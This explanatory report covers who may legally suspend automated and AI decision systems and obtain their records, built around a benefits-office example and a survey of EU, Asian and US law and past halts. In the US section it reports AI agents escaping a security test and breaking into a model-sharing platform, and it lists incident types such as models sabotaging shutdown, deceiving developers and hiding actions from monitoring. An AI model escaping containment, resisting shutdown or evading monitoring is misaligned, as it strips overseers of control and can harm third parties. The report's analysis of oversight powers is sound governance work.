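# Who can suspend an AI system and obtain its operating records, and why these powers are often missing

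## The two powers and what each is for

An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes decisions about people or events, or produces scores and recommendations for others to act on. Benefits offices, banks and hospitals use such systems, and many buy the software from another company. When a system goes wrong, someone must be able to halt it, and someone must be able to get the records of what it did. This report covers who holds those two powers under the law as of December 2026, how an organisation can create them in its own rules and contracts, which records it has to keep, and what happened in cases where nobody held these powers.

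Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day with a system that its supplier built and hosts. A faulty update makes the system wrongly stop 25 payments a day, starting on day 1. The system stops payments directly, without a caseworker checking them first. Staff notice at the end of day 20, after the system has wrongly stopped 500 payments. Only the supplier can disconnect the system, and the supplier keeps its logs for 30 days. This raises the questions of who may switch the system off and who may see what it did.

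Delay makes both problems worse. Each day the system keeps running, it stops another 25 payments. The log from day 1 disappears on day 31, and from then on the office loses another day of evidence every day. The logs from before the update, which show how the system behaved when it worked, disappear sooner, and by the end of day 20 only about ten days of them remain.

### The parties

Two of the terms used here, provider and deployer, come from Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, including public bodies. The benefits office is therefore a deployer and its supplier a provider ("supplier" is the usual word when discussing contracts). An office that wrote its own software and ran it under its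 own name would be both. The Act's definition of an AI system is narrower than that of an automated decision system because it covers only software that infers from its input how to generate an output. A program that only applies fixed rules can fall outside it even if it stops people's payments.

A hosting company runs the computers the system operates on. In the example the supplier does this itself, but a supplier may instead rent servers, and then a company that has no contract with the office controls the machines and the stored logs. The affected person is the claimant, who learns of the fault when the money doesn't arrive.

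Three more parties are outside the arrangement. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over a product or sector. The main one in the AI Act is the market surveillance authority, a national body that polices products on sale. A court can give orders to the parties to a dispute. Outside investigators include auditors, ombudsmen, journalists and researchers. Some are officials with a statutory right to documents, while others can only ask for them.

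### Suspension and its neighbours

A suspension halts a system's operation or use for everyone it affects until the system meets conditions for restarting. An override sets aside one output while the system keeps running, as when a caseworker restores one claimant's payment. To end the harm through overrides, staff would have to re-examine every payment stop, every day, to find the 25 wrong ones, and they would find them only after the payments had stopped.

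Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, distinguishes overriding an output from stopping the system. In the European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk system (the Act's class for sensitive uses) must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. A separate point covers interrupting the system, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), describes human oversight more loosely, as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. An office whose caseworkers can undo single decisions but cannot stop the system might reasonably think that it meets that description.

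Withdrawal and recall are terms of product law. The AI Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which protects future buyers but not a benefits office that already has the software. Recall covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, so it can have the same effect on the office as a suspension. But recall applies to the product, for whichever deployers have it, and its definition does not include resuming use.

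Suspending the system also disrupts work, because the office still has 1,000 claims a day to decide, most of which the system was handling without this fault. The office needs a fallback, meaning a way to keep working in the meantime, such as manual processing or an earlier version of the software. Without one, halting the system may delay more payments than the faulty update stopped.

### Being able to stop, being allowed to, and having to

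The phrase "kill switch" suggests that stopping a system is a matter of engineering. The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that it is mainly a matter of institutions, and breaks it into four questions:

- what can technically be interrupted;
- who has the authority to interrupt it;
- what evidence justifies doing so;
- whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

In the example, the supplier clearly has the ability to suspend the system. The law and the contract determine whether the office has stop authority, the recognised right to order a suspension. Without it, the office can ask the supplier to suspend the system, but the supplier can reply that its engineers see nothing unusual. Perez's last question becomes practical here. The caseworkers know the claimants and noticed the pattern, while the engineers know the software. Unless somebody has settled beforehand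 whose judgement prevails, the system keeps running while they argue.

The ability to stop an AI system and the authority to do so can be missing independently. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, informational, economic and social harms mostly involved a lack of clear legal authority to intervene, while physical harms mostly involved a lack of technical capacity. Harms from a benefits system belong with the economic harms. Because model coding of incident reports is imprecise, the split is better evidence of a pattern than of exact proportions.

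A duty to stop is different from the ability or authority to stop. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. A marked stop button that anyone may press was beside him. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Every rider had the ability and authority to press the button, but no rider was specifically responsible for pressing it.

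Organisations create such a duty with a trigger, the event or evidence that permits or requires a suspension. If ten confirmed wrongful stops in a day *permit* the office's director to suspend the system, the director may still wait for a better explanation, but if they *require* it, waiting is a breach. Article 26 of the EU AI Act places a duty of this sort on deployers of high-risk systems, but Perez points out that it leaves open who may order the suspension, on what evidence, and when use may resume. The article comes into force on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

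### Records that exist, records someone holds, records you can get

Operating records show how a system behaved in use: inputs, outputs, versions, settings, human actions and times. Logs are the part that the system writes automatically. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which show how it functioned, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments, model specifications and staff manuals. The office may have plenty of records about its system. They would explain when the system should stop a payment, but they wouldn't help the office find the 500 payments it stopped by mistake.

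Chappidi and colleagues also note that automatic recording misses some things, including people's reasons, unless a procedure makes someone write them down. The log might show that a new version started running on day 1, but it would probably not show who approved the update or what tests that person had seen. There is no standard list of what to keep. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a framework for opening such systems to review, makes the choice depend on the system, the field and the purpose.

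Even if the right records exist, the supplier in the example holds them, and the office's own legal duties may not change that. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so an office whose supplier has all the logs could comply without having any logs to read.

The office lacks an access power, which is a right to obtain operating records from someone who does not want to give them. Claimants, regulators and courts may each need one too, and a right that works for one of them may not work for another. Because disputes about access take time, it is useful to have a preservation order, a legally binding instruction not to delete records, given before anyone has the right to read them. If the office and its supplier argued until the end of day 45 without such an order, the logs of the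 first 15 days would be gone, along with the evidence behind 375 of the 500 stopped payments. An order in force by day 30 would save every log since the update.

### Why accountability needs both

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

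The benefits office is both an actor, which answers to its claimants, the courts and the auditors, and a forum, to which its supplier answers. Bovens describes the same dual role in government, where civil servants answer to the minister and the minister answers to parliament. If the office cannot get an explanation from its supplier, it has none to give to anyone else.

In 1999 Andreas Schedler divided accountability into two parts that closely match these powers. Answerability is the obligation of officials to inform and explain, and enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on those who violate their duties. Kuppens (2016) reports in a literature review, *Exploring the social accountability concept*, that most definitions contain both parts and treat neither as sufficient alone.

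Access to records is part of answerability. Brinkerhoff (2001), in *Taking Account of Accountability*, distinguishes questions that seek only information from those that seek reasons. The supplier might answer both kinds, reporting that the update affected a few dozen claims and that a mistyped date was the cause. The office has to take these answers on trust unless it has the logs, which would let it count the claims and test whether a mistyped date would produce those stops.

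But records alone do not amount to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's model to machine learning, presents transparency as necessary but insufficient. Some writers think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens sides with those who include sanctions in the definition. He requires only that a sanction be possible, not that anyone impose it. If he is right, the power to suspend a system can improve the answers the office gets even if the office never uses it.

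Suspension is an enforcement power and, unlike most other sanctions, it can prevent imminent harm. A fine next spring would not help the 25 claimants who will lose a payment tomorrow. In Bovens's account of accountability, the consequences an actor may face include a forum blocking or amending its decisions, and suspension looks much like that.

Bovens also holds that accountability is retrospective, and treats orders and directives that steer conduct in advance as control, a wider category. On that view, an emergency halt ordered before anyone has explained anything is not accountability. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, rejects the restriction, arguing that nobody has to wait until a highway is finished to ask how the builders are going about it and judge the answer.

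The example suggests that the disagreement matters less than it seems. A suspension on day 21 rests on 20 days of past conduct, so it is a consequence even in Bovens's sense, though it also prevents further harm. A suspension on day 2, based on one caseworker's suspicion, would be control. The office might still be right to order it, but whoever gave the order would have to account for it, since halting 1,000 decisions a day is also an exercise of power.

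Each power is much weaker without the other. An office that has the logs but cannot stop the system can only measure the damage as it grows. An office that can stop the system but has no logs can prevent further damage, but it must then recheck by hand every payment stopped since day 1 to find the ones stopped by mistake. It also has no good way to tell whether the supplier's repair worked, so it cannot judge when to restart the system.

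The same body need not hold both powers. Brinkerhoff classes ombudsmen, freedom of information laws and investigative journalism as mechanisms with little capacity to enforce, and courts and national audit institutions as mechanisms with a lot. A journalist who obtains the office's records cannot suspend the system and depends on someone with that authority acting on the story.

Outsiders also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The office can blame the supplier's update, while the supplier can blame how the office configured the system. One remedy Bovens lists is to hold the whole organisation accountable. A claimant could then pursue the office without first finding out which engineer made the mistake. The office would have to take the matter up with its supplier, and it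 would need records of versions, settings and times to do so.

Formal powers can also be ineffective. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, an introduction to research on how forums and actors deal with each other in practice, describes parliaments with extensive oversight rights as "paper tigers" if they are unwilling or unable to monitor. A benefits office with an excellent contract could end up in the same position if none of its staff can read a log file, or if nobody is on duty on a Saturday to order the system's suspension.

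## What AI laws say about who may halt a system

Under the EU AI Act, the benefits office, its supplier and a public authority could each stop the faulty system, but on different grounds and at different speeds. Several of these rules do not apply yet. South Korea, Vietnam and China also have binding rules on stopping AI systems or services. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Its state laws on the most capable models require companies to report dangerous incidents but do not give any official the power to stop a model.

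### The EU AI Act, actor by actor

The table lists the Act's provisions on halting a system. It follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, and the provisions that Perez reproduces.

| Who acts | What they may or must do | Who judges the trigger | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
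| Deployer's human overseer, Art. 14(4)(e) | May interrupt a high-risk system | The overseer | None | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer, Art. 26(5) | Must suspend its own use if use according to the instructions may create a risk | The deployer | None for suspending; must notify "without undue delay" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Provider, Art. 20 | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaches the Act | The provider | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
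| National authority, Art. 79 | Must order correction, withdrawal or recall of a risky system that breaches the Act | The authority | At most 15 working days for the company to comply | 2 August 2026 |
| National authority, Art. 82 | Must order measures against a high-risk system that complies but is still dangerous | The authority | Whatever the authority sets | 2 August 2026 |
| National authority, Art. 83 | Must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a high-risk system if formal defects persist | The authority | Whatever the authority sets, then "without delay" | 2 August 2026 |
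| European Commission, Art. 93 | May require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission | None | 2 August 2026 |

In the example, only the supplier can disconnect the system. Article 14 would change that by requiring the provider to supply a high-risk system that the deployer's own overseer can interrupt. The provider must also describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. The overseer decides whether and when to use the stop function, and the article does not oblige anyone to use it. Article 26 requires the office to give its overseers the necessary competence, training and authority, but the office decides how senior they are and whose approval they need before stopping the system. No public authority can operate the stop function or order an overseer to do so.

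As the system's deployer, the office itself has a duty to suspend it. Under the European Commission's text, the duty applies once the office has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so the office can act without knowing the cause and without the supplier's agreement. The office would have to judge whether wrongly stopped payments present such a risk. It would be hard to argue that they do not, since some claimants will have no other money for rent or food. On that reading, the duty would apply from the end of day 20, when staff notice the pattern.

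The rule is weaker for the days before that. A deployer monitors the system according to the provider's instructions, and Perez points out that the Act gives it no independent means of finding risks. A deployer's suspension also covers only its own use. Another benefits office with the same software would keep using it until it noticed its own errors, or until the supplier or an authority acted.

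Under Article 20, by contrast, a supplier must act once it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act. If it learns that the system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. But a supplier that reasonably believes its system conforms has no duty under this article to switch it off, even if the caseworkers disagree. A supplier that accepts its system is faulty may repair it instead of disabling it.

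The office can also become the provider, either by putting its own name on the system or by substantially modifying it. It then takes on the provider's duty to correct, disable or recall the system. The supplier, which may still be running the servers, must give the office information and technical access. Perez notes that the Act requires this help for showing that the system meets the legal requirements, and does not mention stopping the system.

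### Public authorities in the EU

A national market surveillance authority has to evaluate a system before it can order anything under Article 79, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. If the authority finds a breach, the company gets up to 15 working days to fix it. In three weeks, the faulty update would stop another 525 payments. The authority must impose its own restrictions only if the company fails to act in that time.

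Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A provider must report one within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the example might qualify. The report would still go through the supplier first.

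Articles 82 and 83 cover cases that Article 79 leaves out. Article 82 applies to a high-risk system that meets every legal requirement but still endangers people. Article 20 does not require the provider to correct such a system. Article 83 covers paperwork failures, such as missing technical documentation or a missing CE marking, the label a provider uses to declare that a product meets EU rules.

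Perez classes all three as powers over a system's presence on the market rather than over a running system. But he acknowledges that a recall can reach systems already in use, so an authority could order the supplier to switch off the office's copy. The authority would have to rely on the supplier to do it, and Perez finds no rule requiring anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

A July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots), and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that police forces and financial institutions provide. The AI Office can withdraw or recall the systems it is responsible for and order companies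 to retain the data and documents it needs. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance.

If the benefits office's supplier had built the system on its own model, the national authority would still supervise the benefits office. But it could only ask the AI Office to act against the supplier, and the AI Office may take up to four months to say whether it will. At 25 payments a day, the system would wrongly stop about 3,000 payments in that time. The benefits office's duty to suspend the system matters most in a case like this, because nobody else has to act quickly.

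The Commission may use its power over the models themselves "where necessary and appropriate", the loosest condition in the Act. It can first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. Article 93 calls the measure a request, but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases. By then the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. If the Commission recalled a model, every system built on it could stop working, so a benefits office may need its fallback even when the reason for the halt has nothing to do with its own claimants.

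### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including Articles 14, 20 and 26. The new dates depend on the type of system:

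- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, among them recruitment, education, and access to essential services and benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

The amendment kept the original start date of 2 August 2026 for the authorities' powers, but authorities can do little with them for now. An authority that evaluates a system under Article 79 tests it against the Act's requirements, and most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply either, so it is unclear what Articles 82 and 83 cover. In December 2026 an authority can act mainly against practices that the Act prohibits and breaches of its transparency rules. If the faulty update happened today, the Act would probably not oblige the office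 or the supplier to stop the system.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The benefits office could therefore run an old, unchanged system for more than two and a half years after December 2027 without a duty under the Act to suspend it, and a bank could do so indefinitely.

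An organisation can follow Article 26(5) before it applies, but it would need to write the duty into its own rules and, if a supplier runs the system, into the contract as well.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has two relevant laws. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The agency head can send the request to anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency therefore decides whether a shutdown is necessary, and it does not have to prove a breach of any rule first.

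The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company might receive a valid shutdown request and have no such function. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body responsible for it. A wrongly stopped benefit payment would rarely meet the test of imminent bodily harm.

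Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, works more slowly. The science minister may order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties only after an investigation has found one. A company that offers a high-impact system without the required human oversight might have to take it out of service until it has that oversight. The minister cannot use this power against a dangerous system if the company has not violated its duties.

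Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has applied since 1 March 2026. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary". They can do this before the company has failed to act, whereas a national authority in the EU has to wait for that failure under Article 79 of the EU AI Act. Deployers must record the incident, report it and help with the repair, but they have no duty to suspend the system. A Vietnamese benefits office would therefore have to rely on its supplier or the state to halt a system.

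Vietnam also treats older systems differently from the EU. It gives them 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. They may keep running during that time, but the responsible authority can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm.

China's rules concern public-facing services, and their main purpose is to control content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators usually start with warnings and an order to correct, and can order the service suspended if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures on human-like interactive services, such as chatbot companions, go further. Since 15 July, a provider that discovers a major security threat has had to limit functions or stop the service, and store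 the relevant records. Regulators can order it to stop the service if it refuses to correct problems. Neither set of measures is a tool for halting a system that decides benefit claims inside a government office.

### The United States: reports without a power to stop

Two of Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 because of an export-control directive, which the government used because it had no dedicated power over AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, from the same month, did not create one. It tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and the order does not name anyone who may halt a model.

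The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The president called the Accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether Congress or the states should later turn these steps into law. Perez finds no provision in it for halting anything. An auditor might find a good reason to stop a model, but would depend on the company to stop it.

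California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Under SB 53, developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Under the RAISE Act, which takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027, they will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Both laws require developers to tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

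Neither law sets out what the recipient should do next. Officials could ask the developer to stop the model, but if the developer refused, they would need to find a power to compel it in another law.

Colorado's SB 26-189 is closer to the benefits office example, since it covers automated systems used in consequential decisions about individuals. From January 2027, it will let people who receive an adverse outcome request a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. A review can lead to one person's decision being overridden, but the law contains no power to suspend a system that keeps producing errors.

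### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in Congress, would create a federal power to halt a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The benefits system would fall far below that line, though a model underneath it might not. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

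- stop a model producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no direct access to its servers. A company could petition against the order within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime, and a federal appeals court could review it later. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

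The order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and its telemetry (the data it transmits about its own operation). The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would check. But the duty to preserve this evidence would begin only when the secretary issues an order. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the bill sets no minimum period for keeping telemetry before an order arrives. If a company deletes its telemetry after a week, the most useful part could already be gone. Nonpublic material that companies submit to the department would also be exempt from freedom of information laws.

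The trigger also has a gap, because an incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach began inside such a test, with a model that the company had not released. The agents had left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the breach counts, but a bill prompted by that breach ought to cover it clearly. Perez adds that the bill lets the secretary respond only after an incident, not prevent an imminent one, and sets neither an expiry date for an order nor conditions for restarting.

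In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the government very likely could not use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the required minimum. His doubt about speed is a fair objection to the emergency order, since the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult other officials. It applies less to the duty to maintain a working shutdown capability, which a company could use without waiting for the government.

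As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise it lapses in early January and someone has to reintroduce it. As introduced, a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers, including on incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no published text for it. California's S.B. 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

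### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU AI Act, both Korean laws, Vietnam's law, the two Chinese sets of measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only three of these, the EU Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law, apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use a system. The Californian law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for other customers.

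His selection rules affect those numbers. He included laws, official measures and international texts that exist mainly to govern AI, along with the technical standards and company policies used alongside them. He counted a provision if it lets someone order an interruption, or requires someone to carry one out or make it possible. He left out measures against a single user, such as closing an account.

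Seven of the forty documents contain binding stop rules, but this share understates how common such rules are among comprehensive AI laws. Thirteen of the forty are state statutes on companion chatbots, which have much the same content and no stop rules. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of them voluntary. Counting the chatbot statutes as one and excluding those twelve gives seven out of sixteen. Under either count, only three laws apply to a system that is already running, which matters more to someone trying to halt one.

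The selection rules also exclude laws that regulate an existing activity AI has entered, such as vehicle codes and employment discrimination law, and laws that prohibit a particular output, such as a statute against intimate deepfakes. Perez omits China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media because each governs a particular application, although these rules contain suspension powers. None of the forty laws is a data protection, medical device or aviation law.

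Some of the excluded laws are stricter than the AI laws he counted. The Texas Transportation Code, for instance, requires a state department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. The department does not need to find that anyone broke an AI law.

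## How regulators and courts have halted AI systems under other laws

The Texas statute is a permit law. California has used its own permit rules against two robotaxi companies, and authorities elsewhere have halted automated systems under aviation, data protection, human rights, consumer and export-control law. In each case in the table, an authority made the decision and the organisation running the system had to carry it out.

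| Halt | Legal basis | Time taken | Who carried it out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis, California, 2023 | State permit rules | 22 days after an accident | Cruise | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo on California freeways, 2026 | State permit rules | 6 days after the first November incident | Waymo | Still in force on 20 November |
| Boeing 737 MAX, US, 2019 | Aviation safety law | 3 days after the second crash | Airlines | Flights allowed again after 20 months |
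| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | 10 days after a data leak | OpenAI | Service back after four weeks |
| SyRI fraud detection, Netherlands, 2020 | European Convention on Human Rights | Nearly two years after the claimants sued | Dutch government | Permanent |
| Rite Aid facial recognition, US, 2024 | Consumer protection law | Over three years after Rite Aid stopped using it | Rite Aid | Five-year ban |
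| Two Anthropic models, 2026 | Export controls | 3 days after public release | Anthropic | Access back after 19 days |

### Permits

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state. The DMV can therefore stop the cars by suspending the permit or adding conditions to it, without first going to court. The company then has to show why it should get the permit back.

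Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and with no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

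The second reason concerned a video that Cruise showed DMV officials on 3 October, which according to the DMV ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor judgement and found no proof of intentional deception. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with the national road safety regulator, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

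Only Cruise had the footage at first, so the DMV's power to stop the cars depended on what the company chose to show. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV halted Waymo's freeway driving faster, and before anyone had been hurt. On 5 November 2026 three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the department barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

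Waymo had already tried and failed to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled its cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will review it before deciding whether to lift the freeway ban. On 19 November Waymo filed two more federal recalls, but it was still working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

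The order left Waymo's city service running. Rules the department adopted in April authorise it to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A regulator that can restrict only the dangerous part of a service has less reason to hesitate than one that must choose between suspending the whole service and doing nothing. The department's authority ends at the state line (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo itself decided to pause freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well.

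Local officials have much less power. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, published when the freeway service began in 2025, reports a state senator's complaint that Californian local governments cannot regulate robotaxis. The April rules created one exception, which lets local emergency officials close a zone during an incident and requires companies to direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The officials don't have to prove that the cars are faulty, but the closure lasts only as long as the incident.

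Austin's school district had no comparable power. In November 2025, after cameras on its buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo did not agree, and the district could not order the company to comply because Texas has barred cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. A 2025 state law requires companies to obtain authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless vehicles commercially, and the department can suspend or restrict that authorisation.

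The district could also complain to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update to fix the school bus problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Like the caseworkers in the benefits office, the district saw the problem first and had to persuade someone else to act.

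### Safety orders

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an entire type of aircraft by emergency order. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX this way on 13 March 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines crash. A Lion Air aircraft of the same type had crashed the previous October, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor gave false readings.

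After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to revise the instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. After the second, it grounded the aircraft before investigators had established the cause. The order took effect immediately, and aircraft already in the air could fly only to their next planned landing. Even so, Perez notes that the FAA was the last of the main aviation regulators to act. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March.

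The order set no date for the aircraft's return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had reviewed the design and pilot training. A separate directive then listed the corrections airlines had to make to each aircraft before it could fly again. Perez derives from this case a sequence of detection, halt, investigation, repair, validation and conditional return, and finds no equivalent in AI law.

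The benefits office could copy that sequence. It could suspend its system as soon as staff confirmed the pattern of wrongly stopped payments, and restart it once a test by the supplier showed that the repaired version decided those 500 claims correctly. The office would need each claim's input data for that test.

Safety regulators sometimes leave a faulty system in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, its steering assistance feature, by sending them a software update with more driver alerts and restrictions, so the cars stayed on the road. This works only if the update fixes the fault, and Waymo's school bus recall shows the risk of assuming that it has.

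### Data protection

Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a national data protection authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A benefits system that may not process claimants' data cannot decide their claims, so such a ban has the same effect as a suspension. The authority can use the power against public bodies as well as companies, and defying the order can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. (Member states decide whether and how far they fine their own public bodies.)

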